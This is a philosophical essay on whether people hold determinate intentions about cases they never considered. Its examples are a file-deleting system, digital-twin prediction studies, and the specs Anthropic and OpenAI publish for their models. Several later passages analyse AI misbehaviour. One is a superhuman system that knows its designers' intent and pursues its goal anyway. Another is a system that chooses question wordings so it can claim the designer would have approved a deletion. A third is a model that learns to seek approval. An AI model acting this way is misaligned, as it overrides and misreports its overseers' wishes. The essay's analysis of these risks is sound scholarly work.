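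Her intention may also leave the case undecided. In *Vagueness, Response-Dependence and Rule-Following*, Wright (2005) discusses the word "dommal", which the philosopher Timothy Williamson invented. Its definition has only two clauses: every dog is a dommal, and any creature that isn't a mammal is not. A poodle is therefore a dommal and a goldfish is not, but the definition does not settle whether a cat is one. Wright uses the example to question the idea that, for some cases, it makes no sense to ask whether a partly defined word applies. We understand perfectly well what someone means when he asks whether a cat is a dommal.

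The designer's notion of a duplicate may be similar. It may definitely include the second copy of a holiday photograph and definitely exclude two different letters, but leave unsettled whether it includes a matching record that somebody has to keep. We could still sensibly ask whether the accountant's contract was a duplicate in her sense, but the question would have no answer. Primitivism allows this, since a content that we cannot reduce to anything else may still settle very little.

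The designer could deal with vagueness about how similar two photographs must be by setting a threshold, but no threshold would help with the contracts, which are exactly alike. This gap is therefore not vagueness. A primitivist who agrees with Kearns and Magidor that heaps may have a sharp boundary could insist that the designer's intention had one here too, but Boghossian's arguments for irreducible content do not require a primitivist to say so.

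### The instruction and the purpose behind it

The word "duplicate" is not the only guide to what the designer intended. Taken literally, her instruction is something like this:

For any file x, if x has the same contents as another file, delete x.

If the system followed this rule on two copies of a photograph, it would delete both, because each duplicates the other. Nobody would suppose she wanted that, since she gave the instruction to save space without losing anything. That purpose rules out deleting both copies, although her words do not. She may have had no intent about which copy should survive. The choice does not matter for the photograph, but for the contracts it would decide whether the accountant or the safety officer ended up breaking the law.

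The same purpose may cover the contracts. If she wanted to clear out files that nobody would miss, deleting the accountant's copy would defeat that purpose, because the accountant would miss it. She would then have had a determinate intent on Monday that ruled out deleting it, even if the meaning of "duplicate" left the case open. This seems to be the best reason to think she already had an intent about the contracts. It does not depend on what she would say on Thursday, and it is compatible with primitivism, since a purpose has general content just as an instruction does.

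*Davidson on Pure Intending* (Hossein Khani, 2021) describes an example of Donald Davidson's in which someone intends to eat something sweet. He would refuse a poisoned sweet, and he would refuse one in endless other circumstances, not all of which he can foresee. If he had to include every exception in his intention, he could never finish forming it.

Davidson's solution is that to intend to eat something sweet is to judge, without any "if" or "unless", that eating something sweet is desirable. The person makes this judgment in light of what he believes about the immediate future. He does not believe that he will eat a poisoned sweet, so eating one is not among the actions he has judged desirable. He would not have the intention if he did not assume that his sweets are safe, but that assumption is not part of what he intends.

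We can treat the designer in the same way, though Davidson was not writing about instructions. The designer assumed that nobody would be worse off for losing a second copy of a file. Deleting the accountant's contract was therefore not among the deletions she judged desirable, even though she had never made an exception for it. It follows that she did not intend the system to delete the contract, but not that she intended it to keep both copies, because, as Davidson says, a person's beliefs narrow the alternatives without selecting one. Still, if the system is supposed to delete only what she intended it to delete, it has enough reason to leave both copies alone.

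The designer may not have assumed anything about a question she had never considered. The man with the sweet shows that he takes its safety for granted by eating it without checking. The designer likewise did not tell the system to check whether anyone needed the files, but she would have done the same if she had not cared who needed them. Her other behaviour might tell us more. For instance, if she had once excluded the legal department's folders from a similar job, it would be more plausible that she took for granted that the system would leave such records alone.

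A purpose may also conflict with another purpose. Suppose that the designer intended both of these things on Monday:

- The system should delete every extra copy, whoever owns it.
- The system should never cause anyone to break the law.

Both intentions are general, and either alone would settle the case of the contracts. Together they require the system to do something impossible. She was not irrational to hold both, because she did not know about the contracts. People can likewise promise to attend two weddings without knowing that both will be on the same day. If she had ranked the law above saving space, the second intention prevails, and she had a determinate intent overall. If she had never compared them, she was in the position Hart calls indeterminacy of aim. She may not have decided that the law should come first, however obvious that may seem.

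### "That is what I meant all along"

On Thursday the system stops and asks about the contracts. The designer thinks about it carefully and says, "Keep both. That is what I meant all along." From then on she intends the system to keep both, and none of these accounts gives us reason to doubt that. They differ on whether she already intended it before the system asked.

For a robust realist like Boghossian, she is reporting a content that her intention either had or lacked. Her remark is true if she was already using "duplicate" to mean spare copies and wanted the system to leave everything else alone. It is false if she meant exact matches, regardless of who needed them, and had no purpose that excluded the contracts. It is also false if her intention left the case open, because she has then made a new decision and mistaken it for a memory, which is easy to do when the decision seems obvious.

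Wright's equation explains only part of the remark. The designer is now attending to the question, so her judgment can settle by default that she intends the system to keep both files. But the equation connects a person's judgment with what she intends at the time she makes it, so it does not imply that a judgment on Thursday can settle what she intended on Monday.

That requires Wright's claim, made against McDowell, that a person's later words and actions help to fix what she intended. Wright was discussing an intention to type a full stop, so applying the claim to a case the designer had not considered is a further step. If that step is legitimate, the designer's remark, like the landowner's about ramblers, helps to make true what it reports. It does not do so on its own, since Hossein Khani says that an avowal cut off from a person's other attitudes and behaviour is neither right nor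 wrong. If someone finds a note from Monday in which she wrote, "Every second copy goes, even if people complain," the best interpretation may be that she has changed her mind.

Even if judgments help to determine what people intend, the designer may still be detecting something. Richard Holton argues in *Intention detecting* (1994) that Wright conflates whether we detect our intentions with whether we detect the concept of intention. In Holton's view, Wright's account implies only that we don't detect the concept. People's judgments could therefore help to determine what counts as an intention while each person still detected her own intentions. The designer might then be detecting a state that she was already in on Monday, and her remark would be an ordinary report. Holton's argument shows only that this is possible.

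The counterfactual version makes the remark true too easily. If someone had asked the designer the same question on Monday, she would have said the same thing, because the question would have given her the same reason. Almost any decision she makes on Thursday will pass this test unless her circumstances or priorities have changed since Monday, so the test hardly distinguishes making a decision from remembering an earlier intention.

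The table lists the verdicts for the two contracts. All are inferences, and the last column shows the step that goes beyond what the philosophers said.

| Account | Her intent on Monday | "That is what I meant all along" | Step beyond the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright's provisional equation alone | Left open | Settles what she intends now, but not what she intended on Monday | Extends Hossein Khani's point about self-deception to inattention |
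| Wright's claim about later remarks | To keep both, if that best fits everything she says and does | A report that also helps to make itself true | Extends the claim to a case she had not considered |
| Counterfactual version | To keep both, if she would have said so | True if she would have said the same on Monday | Extends Wright's remark about colour to intention |
| Primitivism, if she meant exact matches | To delete one, unless another intention excluded it | A false report, unless another intention excluded deletion | Applies what Boghossian says about "horse" to "duplicate" |
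| Primitivism, if she meant spare copies | Not to delete either; to keep both if she wanted other files left alone | A true report if she wanted other files left alone | The same |
| Primitivism, if her intention left the case open | None | A new decision that she mistakes for a memory | Applies the example of "dommal" to an intention |
| Davidson's background assumptions | None to delete; perhaps none to keep both | True if she means only that she never intended the deletion | Applies the example of the poisoned sweet to an instruction |

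Wright and Boghossian may disagree less in practice than the table suggests. Both can say that the designer is wrong about what she meant if the note from Monday turns up, and both can believe her if she had previously protected the legal department's folders. They clearly disagree only if everything she ever says and does fits her remark equally well. Boghossian could still hold that she meant exact matches on Monday and is now mistaken, but Wright would deny that there was anything left for her to be mistaken about.

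## The predicted answer: what a superhuman predictor could know about an intention

The designer answered on Thursday because the system stopped to ask her. A good enough predictor would not need to ask. Suppose that on Monday, as she types "Delete duplicate files", the predictor already knows how she would answer any question about the two contracts, however it was worded. It still may not know what she intends.

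To make her answers less obvious, suppose that lawyers disagree about whether the accountant needs a separate copy, and that the server is nearly full. There are many fair ways of telling her this and asking what she intends. They all give her the same facts, but they differ in whether they begin with the law or the shortage of space, and in whether they come from the accountant or the manager who pays for the server. Out of 100 such ways, the predictor knows which 70 would lead her to answer "keep both" and which 30 would lead her to answer "delete one".

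Someone who knew that she was about to face the question, but not in what form, should put the chance that she answers "keep both" at 70 per cent. The predictor is certain of all 100 answers, so if it is still unsure whether she intends to keep both, the 70 per cent figure does not measure its confidence.

### Seventy answers and thirty

If only the judgments she actually makes can fix her intent, she has no intention about the contracts on Monday, because she has not yet made a judgment about them, so the predictor cannot detect one. It may still be able to predict what she will intend. If the accountant will raise the matter on Thursday in one of the 70 ways, she will intend to keep both copies from then on. But if the predictor is also the system that asks her, it can choose her intention by choosing the wording of the question.

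This is more uncomfortable if, as Wright claims, later remarks help settle earlier intentions. A system that picked one of the 30 wordings on Thursday would then help settle what she had intended on Monday. Wright could answer that no single remark settles an intention, and that her remark would count for less once somebody noticed how easily another wording would have changed it.

On the counterfactual version of Wright's account, she intends whatever she would judge that she intends if she attended to the question. But there are now 100 ways of getting her to attend to it. If all 100 are equally close to what really happened, then on Lewis's account of counterfactuals it is false that she would say "keep both" if asked, and also false that she would say "delete one". She then has no determinate intent, and the predictor knows this.

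We could go with the majority instead, but the majority depends on how we count. Suppose 50 of the 70 wordings are the same email from the accountant with different greetings. If we count them as one, only 21 wordings favour keeping both, while 30 favour deleting one. We could also choose one wording as the right one and ignore the other 99, but we would need a reason for choosing it. If the reason is that it brings out what she really intends, we are assuming we already know what she intends.

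If her intention has an irreducible content that covers the contracts, some of the 100 answers are wrong. Perhaps by "duplicate" she meant any exact match, and nothing else she intended protected the accountant's copy. Then the 30 answers are correct reports and the 70 are mistakes. Being the majority doesn't make the 70 correct, just as Neil's cow would still be a cow if 17,000 people mistook it for a horse. The predictor could not work out which answers were right just from knowing all of them.

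The split is still evidence, though. People who have made up their minds usually give the same answer however we ask. The predictor could look at designers who wrote down a decision before anyone questioned them, and at designers who had to say which of two identical photographs they had meant the system to keep, a matter on which they presumably had no intent. Suppose that an even or nearly even split, such as 70 to 30, turns up in 2 per cent of the written decisions and 20 per cent of the photograph cases. If the predictor began by thinking it equally likely that the designer did and did not have a settled intent, it should now calculate:

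odds that she had no settled intent = 1 × (0.20 ÷ 0.02) = 10 to 1

That is a probability of about 91 per cent, though the figures are invented. The comparison is weaker if her intention covers the contracts only by implication and she has never worked this out. Such an intention might steady her answers much less than a written decision would, so the predictor could mistake an intention she had not noticed for no intention at all.

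Finally, her intention may have an irreducible content that does not cover the contracts. A predictor that knew this would know all there was to know about her intent. The 100 answers would be decisions she might make, rather than reports of decisions she had already made.

### Deciding and predicting

In the year of his debate with Fuller, Hart and the philosopher Stuart Hampshire argued in *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958) that a person can be certain of his own future actions in two very different ways. He may have evidence, such as how he has behaved before, or he may have made up his mind. They held that he cannot use evidence to become certain of a decision that is still up to him, and that he does not know what he will do until he has decided.

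*Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi 2026) distinguishes predicting from deciding by the reasons that bear on each. A player may predict that she will lose a match because her opponent is better. Or she may decide to lose it, perhaps to save her strength. In both cases she expects to lose, but she has answered different questions. Anybody can ask whether she will lose, and evidence about her and her opponent bears on the answer. Only she can settle whether *to* lose, and she settles it by what she thinks would be good or bad about losing.

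Hieronymi argues that a prediction never turns into a decision. She imagines that you volunteer for an experiment in which neuroscientists put a chip in your brain. They tell you that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime, and you believe them. Believing them will not make you walk. For you to walk intentionally, and not like a puppet, the scientists must also make you decide to walk.

But Hieronymi thinks a person can still make a decision when she is already certain what it will be. Her opponent can reply that someone who is certain she will take a job is certain because she has already decided to. Hieronymi therefore describes a woman who is certain she will adopt a child because she trusts a friend's confident prediction. The woman has not yet decided, because she does not yet see the reasons for adopting in the way her friend expects her to. She can come to see them that way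 without forgetting the prediction. Hieronymi grants that there is no point in deciding about things our efforts cannot affect, such as whether to die someday. But whether the woman adopts depends on her decision, however certain that decision is.

Hampshire and Hart might insist that a woman so sure of adopting must already have decided. Hieronymi's example seems stronger than this reply, since a friend's prediction is evidence about what the woman will do and gives her no reason to want a child. Hieronymi disagrees with them only about whether a person can foresee her own decision. If somebody else foresees it, it doesn't follow that she has made it. If a predictor knows on Monday that the designer will decide on Thursday to keep both contracts, it doesn't follow that she has decided anything by Monday.

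The predictor could tell the designer its prediction, but that would be another way of asking her the question, and it might change her answer. A designer who hated being predictable might say "delete one" just because the predictor had said "keep both". If she always reacted this way, the predictor could be right about her only if it didn't tell her its prediction.

The designer may also disown some of the predicted answers in advance. Hieronymi discusses Professor Procrastinate, who has good reason to write a review but knows he won't. The designer might similarly know that at six o'clock on a Friday she would agree to any deletion if it meant she could go home. A system that acted on this prediction would be right about her answer, but it would be doing something she now hopes nobody will let her do.

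### Whether physical knowledge would be enough

Suppose the predictor works entirely from physics. It tracks every particle in the designer and her office, and calculates that on Thursday her mouth will produce the sounds we write as "keep both". It need not understand English, or even know that she is a person who has given an instruction, so it could predict her answer perfectly without knowing what she intended.

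To infer a designer's intention from facts about particles, the predictor must know which physical states go with which contents. A primitivist thinks no definition will provide this knowledge, but an irreducible content may still be discoverable. If content supervenes on physical facts, a complete physical description leaves only one possible content for the designer's intention, and the predictor only has to find out which. It could begin as people do, by talking to designers and crediting them with the intentions that make the best sense of what they do, and then note which brain states accompany which intentions. Doctors likewise learned from patients which nerves matter to pain, without first defining pain in terms of nerves.

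This method is least reliable for cases nobody has considered. The predictor learns its correlations from cases where the intention is already clear by ordinary interpretation, such as photographs that somebody downloaded twice. It then has to extend those correlations to the contracts, and more than one extension will fit everything it has learned. Kripke's sceptic raised the same difficulty about the woman's past sums. A predictor might reasonably prefer one extension because it is simpler or makes better sense of the designer's purposes, but it would then be interpreting her as her colleagues do, only with much more evidence than they have.

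If Kearns and Magidor are right that content does not supervene on anything else, even perfect interpretation could fail to identify the designer's intention. The designer could have a physical double with a different intention, and the predictor would predict all 100 answers from each of them correctly without being able to tell their intentions apart.

### Simulated respondents

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested how well an existing language model could predict what particular people would say. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave the model each transcript and told it to answer as that person would. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the model chose the person's own answer 69 per cent of the time,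 compared with 27 per cent for random guessing.

The participants did not always agree with themselves either. When they took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated 81 per cent of their answers. Park and colleagues divided the model's accuracy by this figure:

68.85 ÷ 81.25 ≈ 0.85

The simulations predicted the participants' answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers. Simulations that used only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71 per cent on the same measure.

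In a revised version of the paper, Park and colleagues use Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic, and give it survey answers as well as interviews. It matches participants' answers about 73 per cent of the time, while participants match their own answers 80 per cent of the time when asked again. But the extra information did not improve predictions in five economic games, in which people's choices affected how much money they and others received. None of the simulations that worked from a description of the person did better than predicting the average choice for everyone.

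Other researchers have built *digital twins*, which are models of particular people based on long records of their answers. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a public dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions each. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared 1,784 people from this group with their twins in 19 new studies, on 164 outcomes such as whether they would share a certain article.

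Peng and colleagues scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer came to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is off by one step out of six, so it scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, and one given no information about them scored 0.734. Even random answers scored 0.629. The researchers also measured correlation, to check whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did so too. The average correlation was about 0.20, where 1 would mean that the twins' answers rose and fell exactly in line with the people's and 0 would mean no such relationship.

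*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a similar result from the original collection, where twins scored 0.765 with demographic facts alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers added.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a model can score well while capturing so little about individuals. They divide each answer into parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular response to this question + noise

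People differ in general tendencies, such as giving high answers to almost everything, and in particular responses, such as liking jazz more than most people do and coriander less. Noise is whatever changes when the same person answers the same question again. Ahn and colleagues used questions that people had answered twice, about four weeks apart, to estimate that 61 per cent of the variation around the average answers was stable and 39 per cent was noise. Most of the stable part consisted of particular responses. The twins recovered about a tenth of these, whereas people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent.

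In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, the models did worse than a rule that predicted the average answer for everybody. A similar rule might do well with designers. If nine designers in ten would say "keep both", a system that always predicted "keep both" would be right nine times in ten without any information about the particular designer whose server it was tidying.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, make the same point by imagining the twins' answers shuffled at random among the participants. The averages would be just as good, but each answer would belong to the wrong person. In their tests, the twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise warns that a low average error on personality questionnaires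 does not show that a model has captured an individual.

The revised simulations by Park and colleagues did better in this respect. They agreed with the person they represented 73 per cent of the time, and with a simulation that had no personal information 64 per cent of the time. Ahn and colleagues also found that the twins captured far more of people's particular responses on questions about which policies people supported than on the other questions. A model seems to predict an individual best when its information bears directly on the question. A record of how the designer had handled earlier clean-ups would probably help a predictor more than any number of personality tests.

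None of these experiments measured what people had thought before they saw the question. Park and colleagues give the example of a participant who mentions being a full-time student, from which the model can infer that he will not report having a supervisor at work. That prediction concerns a fact that was true of him before the survey. A correct prediction of his opinion on a policy he has never thought about would score the same, although he may form that opinion as he reads the question. Asking him again two weeks later would not show whether he already held the opinion, since a person with steady values may form the same opinion both times.

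These systems are far from the predictor that correctly predicts all 100 of the designer's answers, though later ones may come much closer. Even a perfect score would show only that a system can predict answers.

### Defending an opinion one never gave

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, studied what happens when people explain an answer they did not give. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. One statement was that governments ought to be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When the participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a concealed slip of paper had come away, reversing two of the statements. A person who had strongly agreed that such monitoring ought to be forbidden now seemed to have strongly agreed that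 it ought to be permitted.

Sixty-nine per cent of the participants accepted at least one reversed statement as the view they had given. Three raters who did not know the original answers then judged the participants' defences of their views, and unanimously found that 53 per cent of the participants had argued for the opposite of at least one view they had stated minutes earlier. Strong opinions made reversals easier to notice, but participants still missed about 31 per cent of them when they had marked the very end of the scale.

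This effect, *choice blindness*, may be weaker than it looks. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the switch and say nothing. They showed 64 people pairs of pictures on a computer, asked them to choose one from each pair, and sometimes presented the other picture as the one they had chosen. In the first experiment, which used colour photographs, participants objected to 56 per cent of the switches at the time. Afterwards they identified 83 per cent of the switches they had let pass. Several said they had thought they pressed the wrong key, or that the switches were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils had also widened, a common sign of surprise, at switches they did not mention.

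In the second experiment, which used black-and-white photographs of faces, participants later identified only 29 per cent of the switches they had let pass. Grassi and colleagues also acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to experiments that use conjuring tricks, where people have less reason to blame a computer. Their study is good evidence that people who don't report a switch may still have noticed it, but it does not show that the people in the park had done so.

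*Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* compares two explanations of people who really do not notice. They may be wrong about what their choice is, or they may have changed it without realizing. On the second explanation, the person who defends government monitoring is right about what she now thinks and wrong only to suppose she always thought so. The designer could make the same mistake on Thursday when she says, "That is what I meant all along."

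Whichever explanation is right, a person can sincerely defend a view as her own, with good reasons, even though a record shows she had just said the opposite. So the designer's fluent explanation on Thursday is poor evidence of what she intended on Monday. A system could also mislead her by saying, "On Monday you wanted one copy of each contract deleted." She might accept this and explain why it was sensible. A perfect predictor could know that she would also defend the opposite claim if it told her that instead.

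The experiments do not show that people lack earlier attitudes or intentions. Hall and colleagues need a participant's original answer to say that she later defended the wrong view. The designer had not considered the contracts, so she left no such answer about them. Her later explanation might be a new decision or a correct account of what she had meant, and we can't tell which from choice blindness. The participants were also judging moral statements and pictures, not saying what they intended somebody else to do.

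### Knowing what people meant and not caring

An old argument in AI safety concerns a system that does know what its designers meant. People often sum it up as "the genie knows but doesn't care." *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* attributes one version to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, programmers give a superintelligent system the goal of making humans happy, and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. The system understands that the programmers did not want this and now regard the goal as a mistake, but it carries on because they never built it to want what they wanted.

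We can set out the argument like this:

1. A superhuman system would know what its designers meant.
2. What a system does depends on the goals it has, and knowing what people meant is not the same as having the goal of doing it.
3. Designers may fail to give a system that goal.
4. A superhuman system may therefore know that its designers did not mean it to do something, and do it anyway.

Only the first premise requires a prior fact about what the designers meant. In the drip example there very probably was one. Programmers who had never imagined such a thing could still say truthfully that they had not meant *that*, as the man could say about the dice. The argument is less secure for the designer's contracts. If she had no determinate intent about them, the system can't know what she meant it to do with them, however intelligent it is.

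The danger exists with or without a prior intent, however. We can replace the first premise with the claim that a superhuman system would know how its designers would react. Presumably the programmers would be horrified and say no under all 100 fair ways of asking them about the drip. A system could predict this and go ahead anyway, which would be bad enough whether or not their original intention had already excluded the drip.

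The second and third premises concern the system's goals and how it came to have them, so they do not depend on whether the designers had an intent about the case. The second premise seems hard to deny, since a confidence trickster may understand exactly what his victim wants. Critics have concentrated on the third, which depends on how people build AI systems. They say that if the system will understand what we mean, we should simply give it the goal of doing what we mean. Defenders have replied that programmers must specify a goal before the system is intelligent enough to understand them. By the time it does, the defenders argue, it already has some other goal, and understanding the mistake gives it no reason to correct it.

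That reply suits a system whose programmers write its goal by hand. Some critics now object that it does not apply to language models, which learn much about what people mean from ordinary text before their developers train them to carry out requests. This weakens the reply, because the understanding no longer comes too late. But developers still have to make the model act on that understanding. If they reward answers that people approve of, for instance, they may produce a system that aims at approval and does what people meant only when that is the easiest way to get it.

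If the designer meant nothing definite about the contracts, a system whose goal was to do what she meant would still need other guidance about them. She could add the rule "Do whatever she would say if we asked", but her answer would depend on the wording of the question. Because 30 of the wordings would lead her to approve deletion and 70 would not, a system that preferred to delete files could imagine asking her in one of those 30 ways and accurately report that she would have agreed. To prevent this, she could specify how the system must ask, or tell it to leave a file alone whenever fair questions would bring different answers. She would have to give that instruction herself, because she had no intention about the contracts from which the system could infer it.

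## Published principles for language models: designers' intent in Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, have each published a document describing how they want their models to behave. Both companies expect their models to meet cases that nobody on staff has thought about, and both documents include guidance for those cases.

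Philosophers had described the difficulty before either document took its present form. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguished between aligning a system with a person's instructions, what that person means by them, what the person would want if better informed, and moral values. A system that follows instructions may take them too literally. Gabriel thought that aiming at intentions would help, but that the system would need to understand a great deal about language and human practices, and that people sometimes intend foolish or wicked things. In *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem*, Cosmin Badea and Gregory Artus (2021) took from Wittgenstein the idea that no rule contains the criteria for its own application. A machine can therefore find readings of any written rule that its makers would reject, and this becomes more dangerous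 as the machine gains power. They wanted machines to interpret rules in light of values that nobody can fully write down as rules.

Both companies have since moved in roughly this direction. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Claude had struggled to apply Anthropic's 2023 guidelines to new situations. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says the replacement explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them. OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, asks for both faithfulness to human intent and good judgment in situations that instructions don't address.

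### When the text runs out

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's "intentions for Claude's values and behavior" and has final authority over Anthropic's other guidance. The January 2026 text states that it leaves many questions unanswered. Where it needs interpretation, Claude should choose the reading that makes the document most coherent. The evidence includes the text, the authors' explanations and their views about particular cases, and Claude's understanding of their broader intentions. A coherent reading need not match anything an author had in mind, so this method can produce an answer even where there was no prior intent.

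Askell and colleagues also discuss a business that tells Claude to reply only in formal English, and a customer who then writes in French. The business may have cared about formality and forgotten that some customers speak French, or it may have wanted English regardless of the customer's language. Claude should consider which is more plausible, and if the context doesn't settle it, Claude can reply formally in both languages. That reply roughly satisfies either intention, so Claude does not have to decide which one the business had, or whether it had one at all.

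OpenAI's Model Spec has a *chain of command*, in which OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users. Some of OpenAI's rules are only defaults, which developers or users can override. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what people intend. Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the old and new texts, reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that under the spec GPT should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, and cover every plausible reading of an ambiguous request if it can. It should check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and otherwise seek clarification or offer a safer alternative when needed.

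OpenAI also warns GPT against relying on predictions in a way that would have settled the case of the designer's two contracts too quickly. If a user is about to send an angry email that he will regret, GPT can raise this with him and help him think, but it must not treat its prediction of what he might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Hieronymi draws the same distinction between predicting and deciding. In Gabriel's terms, OpenAI lets the model consider what a better-informed user would want, but only in order to raise the matter with the user. Mowshowitz quotes a further sentence that extends this approach to instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself, including those in the Model Spec.

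Neither company claims that its document covers every case. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which predates the October rewrite, compares the Spec to a written constitution, which "cannot anticipate all possible cases that might arise". At that time the Spec opened with a statement of the company's goals. OpenAI did not want the model to pursue these goals on its own initiative, but said they should help resolve ambiguity in the rules. The goals therefore had much the same role as the statement of purpose that Congress sometimes puts at the start of a statute.

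### Measuring the gaps

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looks for cases that such documents fail to settle. The researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that each set two legitimate values against each other, and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, and found that the models diverged significantly on more than 70,000 requests.

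They then checked answers from OpenAI's models against OpenAI's own document. Where those models disagreed sharply with one another, all of them broke the rules 5 to 13 times as often as elsewhere. The three models that graded the answers also disagreed about what counted as breaking the rules. Their agreement, on a scale called kappa, was about 0.42:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

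If graders would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.42 means they agreed 71 per cent of the time. The graders sometimes noticed different things in an answer or read the same principle differently.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests two methods, borrowed from law, for reducing such disagreement. A panel of language models applied rules to 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The first method revises ambiguous rules so that the models disagree less about them, much as an agency revises a regulation. The second leaves the rules unchanged and gives the models instructions for reading them, similar to the traditional maxims that judges use to interpret statutes. Both methods made the panel's judgments more consistent.

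Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe OpenAI's own set of scenarios for measuring how well models follow the Model Spec. They mention that the company keeps finding "new cases that require specification". OpenAI says the scenarios also help it check whether models interpret the document as the company intended. A model can misread the company's intention about a case only if the company already had one, and in cases that still require specification, it may not have had one yet.

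*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) points out that a good score on any fixed set of scenarios does not solve Kripke's problem. It reports that models trained on addition were nearly perfect on sums of the lengths they had practised, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. A model could likewise pass every published scenario and then behave differently from what its designers intended in new ones. The worked examples in the constitution and the Model Spec are also a finite list, and Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already determine the answers to many of the new examples in the Model Spec, so they teach little about difficult cases.

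### Why disagreement does not prove that nobody meant anything

Readers can disagree about a text even when its writers knew exactly what they meant. The town council, for example, might have decided to allow toy cars and then worded its ban badly. To find out whether the council had an intent, readers would need to look at something other than the wording, such as the minutes.

Models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the text. Most of the twelve models in the stress test came from companies that had not trained them on OpenAI's Model Spec, so a difference between Claude and GPT may only show that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted different things. The results for OpenAI's own models are better evidence about the Model Spec, though training may have failed to teach them even a clear rule.

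Agreement is no more reliable as a guide to intent. Models that have learned from similar books and websites may give the same answer to a question that no author ever considered, just as ten designers might all say "keep both" on first hearing about the asbestos contracts. When researchers rewrite a rule until everybody reads it the same way, they may have recovered what its authors meant or added a distinction that wasn't there, and the panel would agree in either case. Researchers could learn more by asking the authors to write down their answers separately, before seeing the disputed readings. If they all gave the same answer and could point to an earlier discussion of such cases, that would be fairly good evidence of a prior intent.

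### A price for each region

One request in the stress test was for pricing strategies that vary with a region's income, which sets business effectiveness against social equity. A company might use such a strategy to sell medicine cheaply in poor areas, or to charge more in poor areas where people have nowhere else to shop. Suppose a user asks GPT for such a strategy without saying which use he has in mind. Should the model add an unrequested warning about fairness?

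In OpenAI's closest published example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI approves of an answer that supplies the plan and disapproves of one that first makes the user confront the ethics. Whoever wrote the example plainly meant to stop the model from lecturing people about lawful businesses. But a warning about regional prices may be either a lecture or sound commercial advice, since customers tend to get angry when they discover that they pay more than their richer neighbours.

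Suppose for now that one person wrote the example and had never thought about regional pricing. On Boghossian's view, her intention already had its content when she wrote it. If she meant that the model should never raise ethical matters unasked, the warning goes against her intention, even if she now thinks it a good idea. If she meant only that the model should not make people justify themselves before it helps, her intention allows a sentence about fairness at the end of the plan. Her intention may also not have settled the question. The tobacco example fits all three possibilities, so we would need other evidence to tell which is true, such as her notes or the cases she rejected.

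Wright's equation leaves open what the designer intended about regional pricing when she wrote. If a colleague shows her the request today and she says, after careful thought, that she meant the model to include the warning, Wright could count her remark as helping to settle what she had meant, provided it fits the rest of what she says and does. It would not fit if she had spent last year deleting exactly this kind of warning from the model's training data.

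The accounts differ mainly in what counts as success for the model. Boghossian allows that the model could get the designer's intention right or wrong today, before she has said anything. On Wright's view, if nothing she has said or done so far favours either answer, the model can't yet be right or wrong, though her later remarks may determine whether its answer was right.

### Dozens of authors

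Several people wrote each document. The constitution names five people, "several Claude models, and many other contributors". OpenAI says dozens of people have written parts of the Model Spec, that anyone at the company can propose changes, and that a broad group from different departments approves the final text. These people would not all answer the pricing question the same way.

A group's judgments can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. Suppose three people must approve the text, and all agree that GPT should include the warning only if it is both useful business advice and the kind of advice GPT should volunteer.

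| | Is the warning useful business advice? | Should GPT volunteer useful business advice? | Should GPT include the warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lawyer | Yes | No | No |
| Product manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent but the majority's are not, a problem philosophers call the *discursive dilemma*. If the group puts the two majority opinions into the document as principles, the principles require a warning that two of the three people would reject. Even a perfect prediction of all nine answers would not settle whether the group's view is its principles or its verdict, and the group may never have decided.

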